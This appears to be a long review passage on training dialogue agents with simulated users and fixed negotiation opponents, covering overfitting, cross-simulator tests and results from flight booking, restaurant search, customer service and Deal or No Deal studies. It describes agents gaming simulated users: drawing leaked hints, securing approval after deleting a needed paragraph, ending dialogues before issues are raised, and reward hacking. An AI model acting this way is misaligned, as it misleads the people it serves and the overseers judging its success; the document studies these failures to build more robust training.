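Language-model simulators often return to a few typical responses, partly because of their settings. A model picks each token at random from a probability distribution, which a parameter called temperature makes sharper or flatter. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a model at temperature 1 picks them in those proportions. At temperature 0.1, it raises both probabilities to the tenth power and rescales them, so it picks the likelier token 98 per cent of the time. But a higher temperature can't supply variety that the model's distribution lacks. *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) attributes poor transfer to policies that exploit a simulator's most typical behaviour.

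Suppose the simulated user gives its most typical reply to each of five agent messages 95 per cent of the time. About 77 per cent of simulated dialogues (0.95⁵) then follow the same script, and an agent that has learned the script will usually succeed. If real users give each of those replies 40 per cent of the time, only about 1 per cent of real conversations follow the script. In the other 99 per cent, the agent reaches states that it has rarely or never seen in training.

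Predictable replies also make an exploit easier to learn. If a phrase wins agreement every time, every dialogue that contains it reinforces it. If it works 60 per cent of the time, the updates from the failed dialogues make it less probable. In negotiation, the same regularity lets an agent learn the best response to one fixed opponent. *LOGIGEN* compared agents trained with simulated customers that differed only in temperature. The agent trained with a nearly deterministic customer eventually performed worse with a different simulated customer, while the other agent was more robust.

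A simulated user's predictability does no harm where real users are predictable too. For example, most customers give their booking number when an agent asks for it, so the agent can safely rely on that.

### Small differences over several turns

In the airline example from the previous section, the simulated customer accepts an offer 90 per cent of the time and real customers 60 per cent, a ratio of 1.5. If the agent's plan needs five independent acceptances in a row, it works in 0.9⁵ = 59 per cent of simulated dialogues and 0.6⁵ = 7.8 per cent of real ones, a ratio of 1.5⁵ = 7.6.

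This growth also makes simulated results hard to correct. In principle, developers could correct them by giving each simulated dialogue a weight equal to the probability ratio w from the previous section. In the airline example, the average of w² over one turn is 2, so the variance of w is 2 − 1 = 1. Over five independent turns, the variance is 2⁵ − 1 = 31, so a few rare dialogues dominate the weighted average.

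Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a related result for simulators that are given a label assigned after the conversation, such as "purchase". When the agent differs from the one in the logs, the variance of the corresponding ratio is at least (1 + η)^T − 1 after T turns, where η is a lower bound on the variance that each turn introduces. This holds even if the simulator has learned the logged conversations perfectly. One of their remedies is to give the simulator labels for what was true before the conversation, such as "low patience", so that frustration can depend on what the agent does.

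Average return changes less dramatically than these ratios, because the reward is bounded. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* derives a limit on the gap for an agent whose reward at each turn is at most R. If δᵢ is the simulator's error at turn i, measured on the conversations that the agent has with real users, then over H turns

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R × [H × δ₀ + (H − 1) × δ₁ + … + 1 × δ_(H−1)]

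With a constant error of 0.02, the limit is 0.3R for five turns and 1.1R for ten. Early errors raise the limit most because they affect every later turn. The paper concludes that the gap grows with the square of the number of turns, but the formula gives only an upper limit on the gap, which may be much smaller. If the only reward comes at the end, as in the paper's experiments, the same reasoning gives a limit proportional to the number of turns.

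Simulating less of each conversation can limit the growth. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the opening turns of a real conversation and simulating only a few more. With two simulated acceptances instead of five, the ratio of 1.5 grows to 2.25 instead of 7.6. But an agent trained on such short continuations may never learn to ask a clarifying question whose benefit comes later.

### How an agent can exploit a simulated user

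Further training can teach an agent to draw hints out of the simulated customer, whose hidden instruction often includes information that a real person would not volunteer or might not have decided. For example, the agent could ask, "What should I do if the airline doesn't allow this change?" The simulated customer replies, "Cancel it and book the cheapest flight on Thursday morning," which comes from the instruction. A real customer might say, "I don't know, what are my options?", and the agent has not learned to present any.

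*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* reports that role-played simulated users leak correct answers too early. It is still largely a hypothesis that agents learn to provoke such leaks. *LOGIGEN* mentions prompts that elicit extra hints as an example of what an agent could learn, but does not show that its own agent learned to use them.

Document editing provides indirect evidence. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, training with a role-played user lowered a model's BLEU score from 32.2 to 26.1. BLEU measures how closely the wording of the edited document matches a target text. A drop like this could occur if the agent had learned to depend on a user who revealed parts of the target. But the scores are not enough to establish the cause, and the same method raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 82.3 to 89.3 per cent.

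**Getting early agreement.** Suppose an agent deletes a paragraph that the user needs and then writes, "I've tightened the argument, and it reads much better now. Are you happy with it?" The simulated user answers, "Perfect, thank you!" A real user would be more likely to ask why the paragraph is missing.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* also documents that role-played users tend to accept wrong answers. Whether an agent gains from this depends on the reward. In that paper's editing task, the reward was the BLEU score of the final document, so the user's approval alone could not raise the score, although leaked text could. In a sales task, the judge rewards the customer's agreement, so the agent has a direct incentive to obtain it with any phrase that works.

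**Triggering the end of the dialogue.** A customer asks for a refund and a change of address. The agent issues the refund and writes, "Everything is sorted, and there's nothing more you need to do. Goodbye!" The simulator emits its stop marker, and the conversation ends before the customer can mention the address again.

This exploit is hypothetical. It could raise the reward if the judge treats the stop marker as a sign of satisfaction, or if a longer conversation gives the agent more chances to spoil a correct result. In *LOGIGEN*, the stop marker is supposed to mean that the customer's goal has been met, but the reward comes from a separate check of the database. An agent that stopped before changing the address would fail that check. Li and colleagues built a similar safeguard into their cinema simulator, which checks for unanswered questions and incorrect tickets when the agent declares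 the task complete.

In a transcript, exploiting the reward model can look much like exploiting the simulated user. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), an agent talked to a simulated patient while a reward model scored each of its replies. The agent learned to ask several questions at once and to offer the patient ready-made options. The same habits had appeared in an earlier experiment that trained on single replies without a simulated user, so flaws in the simulated patient are not needed to explain them.

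### When average accuracy is not enough

Developers usually train a simulator to predict users' replies as accurately as possible on average. In their work on policy-aware simulator learning, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose a different aim. Let V_π(M) be policy π's expected return in the real environment M, and V_π(M̂) its expected return in the simulator M̂. The best simulator is the one that minimises

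max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

This is the largest error that any policy under consideration could reveal. A simulator that is 99 per cent accurate on average can still do badly by this standard if a policy can learn to visit the remaining 1 per cent repeatedly.

Suppose that in 1 per cent of logged conversations, the agent claims an offer is about to expire. The simulator predicts customers perfectly in the other 99 per cent. After a deadline claim, it always accepts the offer, whereas real customers always refuse. The transfer gap is 1 point for an agent that behaves like those in the logs, but 100 points for an agent that makes the claim in every conversation, even though the simulator is the same.

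Dann and colleagues express this with a coverage constant, κ, which is the largest ratio between how often any policy under consideration reaches a situation and how often that situation appears in the logs. The gap is at most κ times the simulator's average error on the logs, with each error weighted by how much it can affect the return. In the deadline example, κ is at least 100, so an average error of 1 per cent is compatible with a gap of 100 points. If deadline claims never appear in the logs, κ is infinite and the limit gives no assurance.

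The simulator's average accuracy on the logs can therefore be misleading when the trained policy often visits situations that are rare in the logs, the simulator is wrong about them, and those errors affect the return. A small κ and a small average error together limit the gap between simulated and real return, but a large κ alone does not prove there is a problem, since the simulator may still be right in unfamiliar situations.

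Training a simulator for prediction can make errors that affect success more likely, because a simulator with limited capacity may use it on details that are hard to predict but irrelevant to success. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A predictive model may try to reproduce the static at the expense of things the agent can control. In dialogue, much of a customer's message is greeting, phrasing and spelling, while the decision to accept or refuse may take one word. A simulator can therefore get better at predicting the text on average without getting better at predicting that decision.

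To find the important errors, Dann and colleagues train a separate policy whose reward is the simulator's prediction error. This policy learns to reach situations where the simulator is wrong, and the developers collect real data there and retrain the simulator. Dann and colleagues prove that the highest total error such a policy can collect, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on the gap between simulated and real return for every policy. The separate policy may also find errors that don't affect the return, whereas an ordinary agent learns to exploit only those that raise its score.

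The experiments used simulated physical systems, with no dialogue. On a pendulum task, this approach raised the average prediction error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in the sensitive regions from 0.178 to 0.081. In another set of experiments, new policies trained entirely inside the policy-aware simulators came close to the best possible real return on all four tasks, while those trained entirely inside conventional simulators failed on three. The two kinds of simulator were trained on different data and with different objectives, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

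Applying the method to dialogue would require real people to talk to an agent that deliberately steers conversations towards the simulator's mistakes. Researchers can collect a million steps of such data from a pendulum, but not from customers.

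## Evidence from booking and customer-service agents

Evidence of overfitting to simulated users predates language-model agents. In the early 2000s, researchers who trained booking agents by reinforcement learning usually tested each agent with the same simulated user it had trained with, and several groups reported that their agents outperformed hand-written ones. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) objected in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* that this amounted to testing on the training data, and they also tested agents with other simulated users.

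### Flight booking with three simulated users

Three existing models of user behaviour were fitted to 697 recorded conversations in which 97 people booked travel with four automated systems. The bigram model, the earliest kind, predicts the user's next act from the system's last act alone. The Levin model adds some structure, such as the probability that a user answers the question and volunteers further details. The Pietquin model also gives the simulated user a goal and a simple memory.

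The agent had to fill in and confirm the origin, destination, date and time of a flight. Each slot could be unknown, known or confirmed, which gives 3⁴ = 81 states. In one turn, the agent could ask for any slot, confirm it explicitly ("Are you flying to London?"), confirm it implicitly by mentioning it in passing, or leave it alone. The agent earned 20 points for a complete booking and lost 1 point for every system action. Each agent trained for 100,000 dialogues, and training for ten times as many produced the same policy.

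In the tests, Schatzmann and colleagues awarded 25 points for each slot filled and another 25 for each slot confirmed, and again subtracted 1 point per action. The agent trained with the bigram user scored 129.9 with that user, 20 per cent more than the best hand-written system (108.2). With the Pietquin user it scored 62.9, far below the hand-written system. The agent trained with the Pietquin user did well with that user, so the low score was not simply due to the user being too difficult. All three agents scored about the same with the bigram user, so testing with that user alone would not have shown that one of them was much worse.

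The bigram agent scored low because it had learned, in many states, to confirm a slot implicitly without asking a question. In the recorded dialogues, systems usually combined implicit confirmations with a question, so users replied. The bigram model could not learn that the question had prompted the reply, so it replied to bare confirmations too. The Pietquin user often said nothing, especially if the value was correct, and the agent could waste several turns waiting for an answer.

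All three agents also opened by asking for all four slots at once. On average, they requested more than 90 per cent of the unknown slots in each state, compared with 24 to 43 per cent for the hand-written systems. Schatzmann and colleagues expected real callers to misunderstand such requests or hang up, and the speech recogniser to make more mistakes with the long answers. The cross-simulator test could not expose these problems because none of the three simulated users reproduced them, and such a test will miss any exploit that works on every simulator it includes.

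Schatzmann and colleagues also checked the learned policies against real conversations. They measured how closely the system's actions in each recording matched a learned policy, and whether closer matches earned higher scores. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin agent's policy, 0.21 for the Levin agent's and 0.16 for the bigram agent's, the same order as in the simulated tests. They dismissed the lowest correlation as not statistically significant, but their threshold of 0.195 is for a sample of about 100 conversations. With the 643 they used, the threshold is about 0.08, and all three correlations exceed it. The check also provides little evidence about the most important behavior, opening with a request for four slots at once, because the recorded systems did not do this.

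The bigram agent's two scores differ by 67 points, but the researchers tested only finished agents, so these results cannot show whether held-out scores fell during training.

Other developers adopted the method. *A Corpus-free State2Seq User Simulator for Task-oriented Dialogue* (2019), for example, trained agents to book cinema tickets and restaurant tables, each with a different simulated user, then tested every agent with every user. It used the results to rank the simulators, assuming that a better simulator produces agents with a higher average score.

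### Hand-written rules or learned behaviour

The bigram user is an early example of a learned simulator. In 2016, Li and colleagues warned of loopholes in such simulators and preferred hand-written rules. They had only 280 labelled dialogues and thought a learned simulator would need far more to cope with unfamiliar situations. Their warning about loopholes was a prediction, and they did not compare agents trained with the two kinds of simulator.

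Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, made that comparison and included people in the tests. They built six simulators of a user who wants to find a restaurant, ask about it or book a table. Three chose the user's next act by hand-written rules, and three had learned to choose it from recorded conversations. The simulators also differed in whether they filled in templates, retrieved real users' sentences or generated new ones.

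Shi and colleagues trained one agent with each simulator, using the same algorithm and reward, and ran 200 dialogues for each of the 36 agent-simulator pairings. They also recruited 100 people to test each agent. Each person received a goal and afterwards reported whether the agent had solved the problem, with "partially solved" counting as half a success. The table gives success rates in per cent. The third column is the average over the five simulators the agent had not trained with.

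| Simulated user in training | Same simulator | Other five simulators | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 97.5 | 78.9 | 81.4 |
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 90.0 | 94.3 | 90.6 |
| Rules, generated sentences | 95.0 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Learned, templates | 99.0 | 54.1 | 78.1 |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 93.5 | 50.0 | 82.3 |
| Learned, end to end | 77.0 | 39.9 | 60.7 |

The agent with the highest score on its own simulator, 99 per cent, came second to last with people. The agent that did best with people had the second-lowest score on its own simulator. Without the end-to-end agent, which did badly everywhere, people's reports correlate at −0.76 with the agents' scores on their own simulators and at +0.82 with their scores on the other five. With all six agents, the correlations are 0.68 and 0.84. Five or six agents is a very small sample, and each figure for people has a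 margin of error of 5 to 7 points, but scores on the other simulators predicted people's reports better in both cases.

Shi and colleagues observe that agents usually did best with the simulator they had trained with. Their results only partly support this. Four of the six agents did better with at least one other simulator, mainly because some simulators were easier. Five of the six, for example, succeeded in at least 96 per cent of dialogues with the learned simulator that used templates.

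The agents trained with learned simulators did worse with people largely because they had less practice with one kind of request. After a recommendation, a real customer may ask whether there is anything else. The rule-based simulators had an explicit rule for this request, while the learned ones made it less often. Their agents were therefore unprepared for the request, rather than exploiting a loophole in the simulator. This supports Li and colleagues' preference for rules, though for a different reason from the one they gave.

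Simulators that produced more realistic dialogue did not reliably train better agents either. Ten volunteers read conversations between the simulators and a hand-written system, and gave the learned simulator with templates the highest overall rating, 4.74. They gave the rule-based simulator with generated sentences 3.36. Yet people reported a success rate of 90.4 per cent for the agent trained with the lower-rated of these two simulators, and 78.1 per cent for the agent trained with the higher-rated one.

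The held-out simulators also exaggerated some failures. The agent trained with the learned template simulator succeeded in about 30 per cent of its dialogues with the three rule-based users, but in 78.1 per cent of those with people. Its low held-out score was a useful sign of how it compared with other agents, but a poor estimate of its success rate with people.

### A small held-out decline in restaurant search

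In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018), Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues trained agents to recommend restaurants and tested them at two stages of training, so their results can show whether performance declined with users not seen in training.

The researchers compared a rule-based simulator with a neural one that they had trained on 1,609 recorded dialogues. The rule-based simulator followed an agenda, like the cinema-ticket simulator, and passed its dialogue acts to the agent in a structured form. The neural simulator wrote sentences, which a parser converted into the same form. It sampled its words at random, so it could reply differently in the same situation. Both simulated users could change their goal if no restaurant met their original requirements.

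Kreyssig and colleagues trained five agents with each simulator, each from a different random seed. The reward was 20 points for a successful dialogue minus 1 point per turn. A dialogue succeeded if the recommended restaurant met the user's final requirements and the agent supplied the details the user wanted, such as the phone number. The table gives the agents' average success rates (%) after 1,000 and 4,000 training dialogues. Each agent had 1,000 test dialogues with each simulator.

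| Simulator in training | Training dialogues | Rule-based user | Neural user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 1,000 | 98.4 | 42.3 |
| Rule-based | 4,000 | 99.5 | 45.5 |
| Neural | 1,000 | 97.3 | 95.4 |
| Neural | 4,000 | 94.0 | 96.6 |

The last two rows show an early decline in held-out performance. Between 1,000 and 4,000 dialogues, the agents trained with the neural simulator improved by 1.2 points with that simulator but lost 3.3 points with the rule-based one. The rule-based simulator did not become more difficult, so difficulty cannot explain the loss. Kreyssig and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to exploit shortcomings of the neural simulator, but they do not identify those shortcomings. Li and colleagues had predicted that agents would exploit learned simulators in this way.

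The decline is small. The agents still succeeded in 94 per cent of their dialogues with the rule-based user, although their failure rate more than doubled, from 2.7 to 6.0 per cent. The best of the five succeeded in 99.9 per cent at the earlier stage and 99.8 per cent at the later one. Chance variation in the test dialogues is too small to explain the 3.3-point drop in the average. Differences between training runs are a more serious concern with only five seeds, but Kreyssig and colleagues observed the decline in all five. If each seed were equally likely to go up or down, all five would go down 1 time in 32. Measurements at only two stages cannot show when the decline began or whether it would have continued.

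The agents trained with the rule-based simulator had a much larger gap but no decline. After 4,000 dialogues they succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time with the rule-based user and 45.5 per cent with the neural user, a gap of 54 points. The gap had been 56 points after 1,000 dialogues, and both scores rose after that. Most of the gap must therefore have existed before training or developed during the first 1,000 dialogues. Part of it may come from the parser, because these agents were trained only on structured acts from the rule-based user and never encountered the parser's mistakes.

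Kreyssig and colleagues then tested four of the agents with people, who spoke to each agent in 250 dialogues and judged whether each dialogue had succeeded. From the agents trained on each simulator, the researchers picked the one that scored best with the neural user and the one that scored best with the rule-based user.

| Simulator in training | Reason for selection | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
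| Neural | Best with the neural user | 91.8 |
| Neural | Best with the rule-based user | 93.4 |
| Rule-based | Best with the neural user | 90.0 |
| Rule-based | Best with the rule-based user | 88.5 |

In both pairs, people had more success with the agent selected using the simulator it had not trained with. The agent that scored 93.4 per cent had trained for 1,000 dialogues, compared with 4,000 for the one that scored 91.8. These results would be expected if later training had made agents slightly worse for people. But the differences within the pairs are about 1.5 points, and with 250 dialogues per agent, each difference has a standard error of more than 2 points. The neural simulator's advantage over the rule-based one averages 3.4 points with a standard error of 1.8, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

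The 45.5 per cent figure also greatly underestimated performance with people. The best rule-trained agent reached 71.5 per cent with the neural user but 90 per cent with people. These two figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers gave people only achievable goals, whereas simulated users sometimes had to change theirs. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the experiment by Shi and colleagues.

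People did better with agents trained with the learned simulator in the experiment by Kreyssig and colleagues, but with agents trained with rule-based simulators in the one by Shi and colleagues. The range of behaviour that the agents encountered in training may explain the difference. Kreyssig and colleagues' neural simulator added variety, while Shi and colleagues' learned simulators left out much of a common request. Neither experiment varied the range of behaviour on its own, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

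*ConvLab-3* (2022), which presents a toolkit for building dialogue agents, compares agents trained with a rule-based simulator and with two simulators learned from data, testing each agent with all three. The agent trained with the rule-based simulator excelled only with that simulator. An agent trained with one of the learned simulators did best with both learned simulators, and with the rule-based simulator it did only slightly worse than the agent trained on it. This resembles the pattern Kreyssig and colleagues found, but without tests at different stages of training, the results are not evidence of a decline.

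Recent cross-simulator tests use language models as the held-out users. *MIMESIS* tested agents with nine of them and recommends judging a simulator both by how closely it resembles people and by how well agents trained with it perform elsewhere.

### A larger decline with a language-model customer

*LOGIGEN*, published in March 2026 by researchers at Baidu and Tsinghua University, reports the clearest decline in held-out performance for customer-service agents. The paper is mainly about generating training tasks, but it includes an experiment on "user simulator hacking".

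Each task consists of a database, a set of business rules, a description of what the customer wants and the correct final state of the database. The database enforces many of the rules. For example, it rejects a business-class booking for an employee whose grade allows only economy. The system generated about 20,000 tasks in eight fields, including travel, retail and insurance.

The reward comes from comparing the database with the correct final state, with no language model judging the conversation. If four rows are wrong at the start, the agent receives 0.25 for correcting one. It loses 0.25 if it undoes the correction, and it is also penalised for trying to break a rule.

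The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on a subset of the tasks, without first fine-tuning it on successful dialogues. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, at a temperature of 0.1 in one run, which made its replies nearly deterministic, and 1.0 in the other. Throughout training, the researchers tested both agents on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that revises the retail and airline tasks and adds telecoms support. They ran the tests once with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and once with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training.

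The agent trained with the low-temperature customer learned faster and earned more reward throughout. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the tests, this agent's scores stayed high until the end. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, its scores rose and then fell. The fall was sharp on the retail tasks, where scores peaked between about steps 600 and 700. The agent trained with the customer at temperature 1.0 held steady or improved in the GPT-4.1 tests, and its scores there eventually passed the other agent's.

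This design leaves the explanation that the agent's behaviour came to depend on how DeepSeek-V3.2 replies, and rules out several others. The agent cannot have gained its reward by influencing a judge, because there was none. It could have exploited the way the reward counts partial progress, but that should have lowered its test scores with both customers, as should a general collapse in training. Memorised tasks cannot explain the difference, since both customers presented the same benchmark tasks. Nor can GPT-4.1 being a harder customer, because its difficulty did not change between step 600 and the end of training.

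*LOGIGEN* infers from the scores alone that the agent was exploiting its simulated customer, and the experiment does not show what it exploited. The agent could have learned to ask, "Shall I proceed with the usual option?", because the low-temperature customer always replied with the exact product and payment method in its instructions. GPT-4.1 might answer "Yes, please", and the agent would have to guess. Or the agent could have stopped confirming details because DeepSeek-V3.2 always volunteered them in the same order. Either habit could produce the same curves, and distinguishing them would require reading the failed dialogues.

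The higher training reward alone is weak evidence of exploitation. A simulated customer at temperature 0.1 may also be easier to serve, since it is less likely to wander from its instructions or mention the wrong order number, so an agent could earn more reward without exploiting anything. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that agents trained with supervised simulators reached high success rates sooner, and they attribute this to the simulators following only the main paths through a conversation. In *LOGIGEN*, the evidence of overfitting is that the score fell with GPT-4.1 but held with DeepSeek-V3.2.

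GPT-4.1 is another language model, so it is unclear how people would have responded to the late checkpoints. The tests by Kreyssig and Shi suggest that a held-out simulator can greatly exaggerate a failure, although their simulators were much simpler. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customer with people in 165 *τ-bench* tasks and kept everything else the same, but *LOGIGEN* did not do this for these agents.

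The size of the decline is also uncertain. *LOGIGEN* plots the results as curves but doesn't give the peak or final scores, and it mentions no repeated training runs. Kreyssig and colleagues found a much smaller effect, but they reported exact averages and saw the same direction in five seeds. The length of training may explain some of the difference. *LOGIGEN*'s main run used 64 tasks per step, with eight attempts at each. If the experiment used the same settings, the peak came after more than 300,000 dialogues, whereas a full run by Kreyssig and colleagues used 4,000.

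In the comparison, one agent trained with a more variable version of DeepSeek-V3.2 as its simulated user did not decline with GPT-4.1 during the experiment. This result is too narrow to establish *LOGIGEN*'s conclusion that more varied simulated users are the key to preventing this failure. *LOGIGEN* describes raising the temperature as a first step and proposes training with several different models as simulated users.

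### A benchmark score from the training simulator

*LOGIGEN*'s main result is that its 32-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 79.5 per cent of τ²-bench tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, so the figure measures performance on new tasks with the same simulated customer. The main run used temperature 1.0, the setting that held up better in the experiment. But the main agent had a different starting point and training data from the experiment's temperature-1.0 agent, so the experiment does not show how the main agent would score with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

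*LOGIGEN* compares this agent with many others, but the simulated customer varies from row to row. These are some of the overall scores, in per cent:

| Agent | Simulated customer | τ²-bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | 80.0 |
| *LOGIGEN* 32B, reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.5 |
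| *LOGIGEN* 32B, fine-tuning only | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.7 |

The half-point difference between GPT-5 and the *LOGIGEN* agent is weak evidence of which is better, because the two agents served different simulated customers and only one had trained with its customer. For some other agents, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the comparison doesn't specify which simulated customer was used.

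The last three rows are easier to compare because they use the same simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.2. Training raised the score by 38.8 points, of which 22 came from initial fine-tuning on about 3,000 successful dialogues and 16.8 from reinforcement learning. Probably not all of this gain depends on DeepSeek-V3.2, since the agent also had to learn to use the tools and follow the business rules, but it is unknown how much would carry over to another customer.

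The 32-billion-parameter agent reached 77.5 per cent with fine-tuning alone on the full set of 20,000 dialogues, only 2 points less than the agent that also had reinforcement learning. With the 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning alone scored 72.1 per cent, against 71.8 with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2 also played the customer in the fine-tuning dialogues, so both methods could have made the agents somewhat dependent on it. If switching to other customers lowers the larger reinforcement-learning agent's score by over 2 points more than it lowers the fine-tuned agent's, the fine-tuned agent would be better for those customers.

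## Training against a fixed opponent in negotiation and sales

The agents in the previous section served customers who wanted them to succeed. In negotiation and sales, the simulated partner has interests of its own, and the agent's best move depends much more on how the partner bargains. An agent trained against one fixed opponent can earn a high return with a strategy that fails against another.

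### Best responses to a frozen opponent

In a game, the value of a move depends on what the other player does, and the other player can change strategy. If the opponent's policy is fixed, training becomes a single-agent problem. The solution is a *best response*, the policy with the highest average return against that opponent.

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point, a loss scores -1 and a draw scores 0. The frozen training opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The table gives the average return per game against this opponent and two others.

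| Agent's policy | Training opponent (50% rock) | Opponent with 50% scissors, 25% each of the rest | Opponent who always plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +0.25 | +1 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mix of all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best response is to play paper every time. Mixing in other moves cannot help, because the return of a mixture is the weighted average of the returns of its moves. The equal mix breaks even on average against every opponent, including the training opponent, so training moves the policy away from it. This happens even if the opponent's habit is very weak. If the opponent played rock 34 per cent of the time and the other moves 33 per cent each, always playing paper would still be the best response, gaining 0.01 points per game on average.

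A best response to a fixed opponent can also work on other opponents who share the habit it exploits. If the fixed opponent overplays rock and most people do too, paper works on both. In a negotiation, the simulated opponent might concede whenever the agent repeats its demand. How much an agent trained to exploit this habit suffers later depends on how many of its new opponents share it.

### When both partners learn

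Updating the opponent during training removes the fixed target, but the two agents can then develop habits that work only with each other. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues call this *joint-policy correlation* and consider it a "severe problem" for agents that learn independently alongside each other.

Researchers measure this overfitting by training the same pair of roles several times from different random seeds, then swapping partners between the runs. If D is the average return of partners who trained together and O is the average after swapping, the proportional loss is (D − O) / D. A pair that averages 30 points together and 20 with swapped partners loses a third of its return. The new partners come from the same training procedure as the old ones, so they should be about equally skilled, and the loss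 is unlikely to come from facing harder partners.

In *Deal or No Deal? End-to-End Learning of Negotiation Dialogues*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a model to imitate human negotiators, then improved it by reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of the imitator. They froze the copy because updating both agents made their language diverge from human usage. Two agents that learn together can settle on any code that earns them points, but a frozen partner that learned from people responds sensibly only to messages that resemble human ones. Freezing the partner keeps the agent's language close to human usage, but it also means the agent trains against only one bargaining style.

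### Deal or No Deal with frozen and co-trained partners

In the game that Lewis and colleagues introduced, two players divide a set of books, hats and balls. Each player knows only their own point value for each item. They exchange messages and must both confirm the same division, or neither scores anything.

Wang and colleagues used this game to compare frozen partners with partners that learn. They trained Qwen 3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. The models had no example negotiations to imitate, so they had to learn both the message format and the bargaining from the reward. An agent's reward was the value of the items it received, minus a penalty for invalid actions. In the conventional runs, the frozen partner was either the agent's own starting model or DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is much larger.

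The *IB-RL* method trains two agents with separate weights in the same dialogues. Each agent has its own reward, and GRPO calculates its advantages and updates its weights separately. The current versions of the two agents play each other in 70 per cent of the dialogues. In the rest, one agent plays an older saved version of its partner, which discourages the pair from developing conventions that work only between their latest versions.

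After training, the agents played 1,000 new scenarios with each partner. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in agreement. None of the agents had trained with GLM-5.2, and only some had trained with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Agent | Own training partner | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, frozen Qwen partner | 86.5 | 43.1 | 52.3 | 17.9 |
| 4B, frozen DeepSeek partner | 56.7 | 40.6 | 56.7 | 37.3 |
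| 4B, co-trained, first agent | 51.7 | 65.7 | 72.3 | 64.4 |
| 4B, co-trained, second agent | 51.7 | 58.9 | 64.9 | 62.8 |
| 9B, frozen Qwen partner | 89.7 | 79.4 | 59.6 | 56.3 |
| 9B, frozen DeepSeek partner | 86.4 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 46.2 |
| 9B, co-trained, first agent | 97.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 | 71.9 |
| 9B, co-trained, second agent | 97.4 | 92.9 | 92.7 | 70.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents trained with a frozen partner learn that partner's regularities, and that co-training largely prevents this. The first row fits their account well. The 4B agent reached agreement in 86.5 per cent of games with its training partner, but in only about half of games with the two unseen models.

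The 9B agent that trained with DeepSeek does not fit this pattern. It reached agreement slightly more often with GLM-5.2, which it had not encountered in training, than with DeepSeek, so its transfer gap is −2 points. Its agreement rate fell sharply only when it played a copy of itself, and the co-trained 9B agents also lost about 26 points when playing copies of themselves.

The paper's headline comparison is between the first co-trained 9B agent, which reached 98.4 per cent agreement with DeepSeek, and the same DeepSeek-trained agent, which reached 86.4 per cent. Overfitting to DeepSeek cannot explain the difference, because it would have raised the DeepSeek-trained agent's score, which is the lower one. The paper's evaluation rules exclude an agent's results with its own training partner from comparisons between methods. GLM-5.2 provides a fair test because none of the agents was trained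 with it. With GLM-5.2, the co-trained agents reached 94.8 and 92.9 per cent and the DeepSeek-trained agent reached 88.4 per cent, a smaller margin in favour of co-training.

### Agreement rates and returns

The agents were trained to maximise the value of what they kept, not the agreement rate, which an agent can raise by giving everything away. An agent's return, apart from any penalties, is roughly its agreement rate multiplied by the average share of the available value it kept in completed deals. An agent that received every item in every game would score 1.

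| Agent | Own training partner | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, frozen Qwen partner | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 4B, frozen DeepSeek partner | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 4B, co-trained, first agent | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 4B, co-trained, second agent | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 9B, frozen Qwen partner | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 9B, frozen DeepSeek partner | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
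| 9B, co-trained, first agent | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 9B, co-trained, second agent | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

On this measure, most of the gap in the first row disappears. The 4B agent kept only 26 per cent of the available value in deals with its training partner, so its many agreements earned it little. It did about as well with DeepSeek, closing far fewer deals but on better terms.

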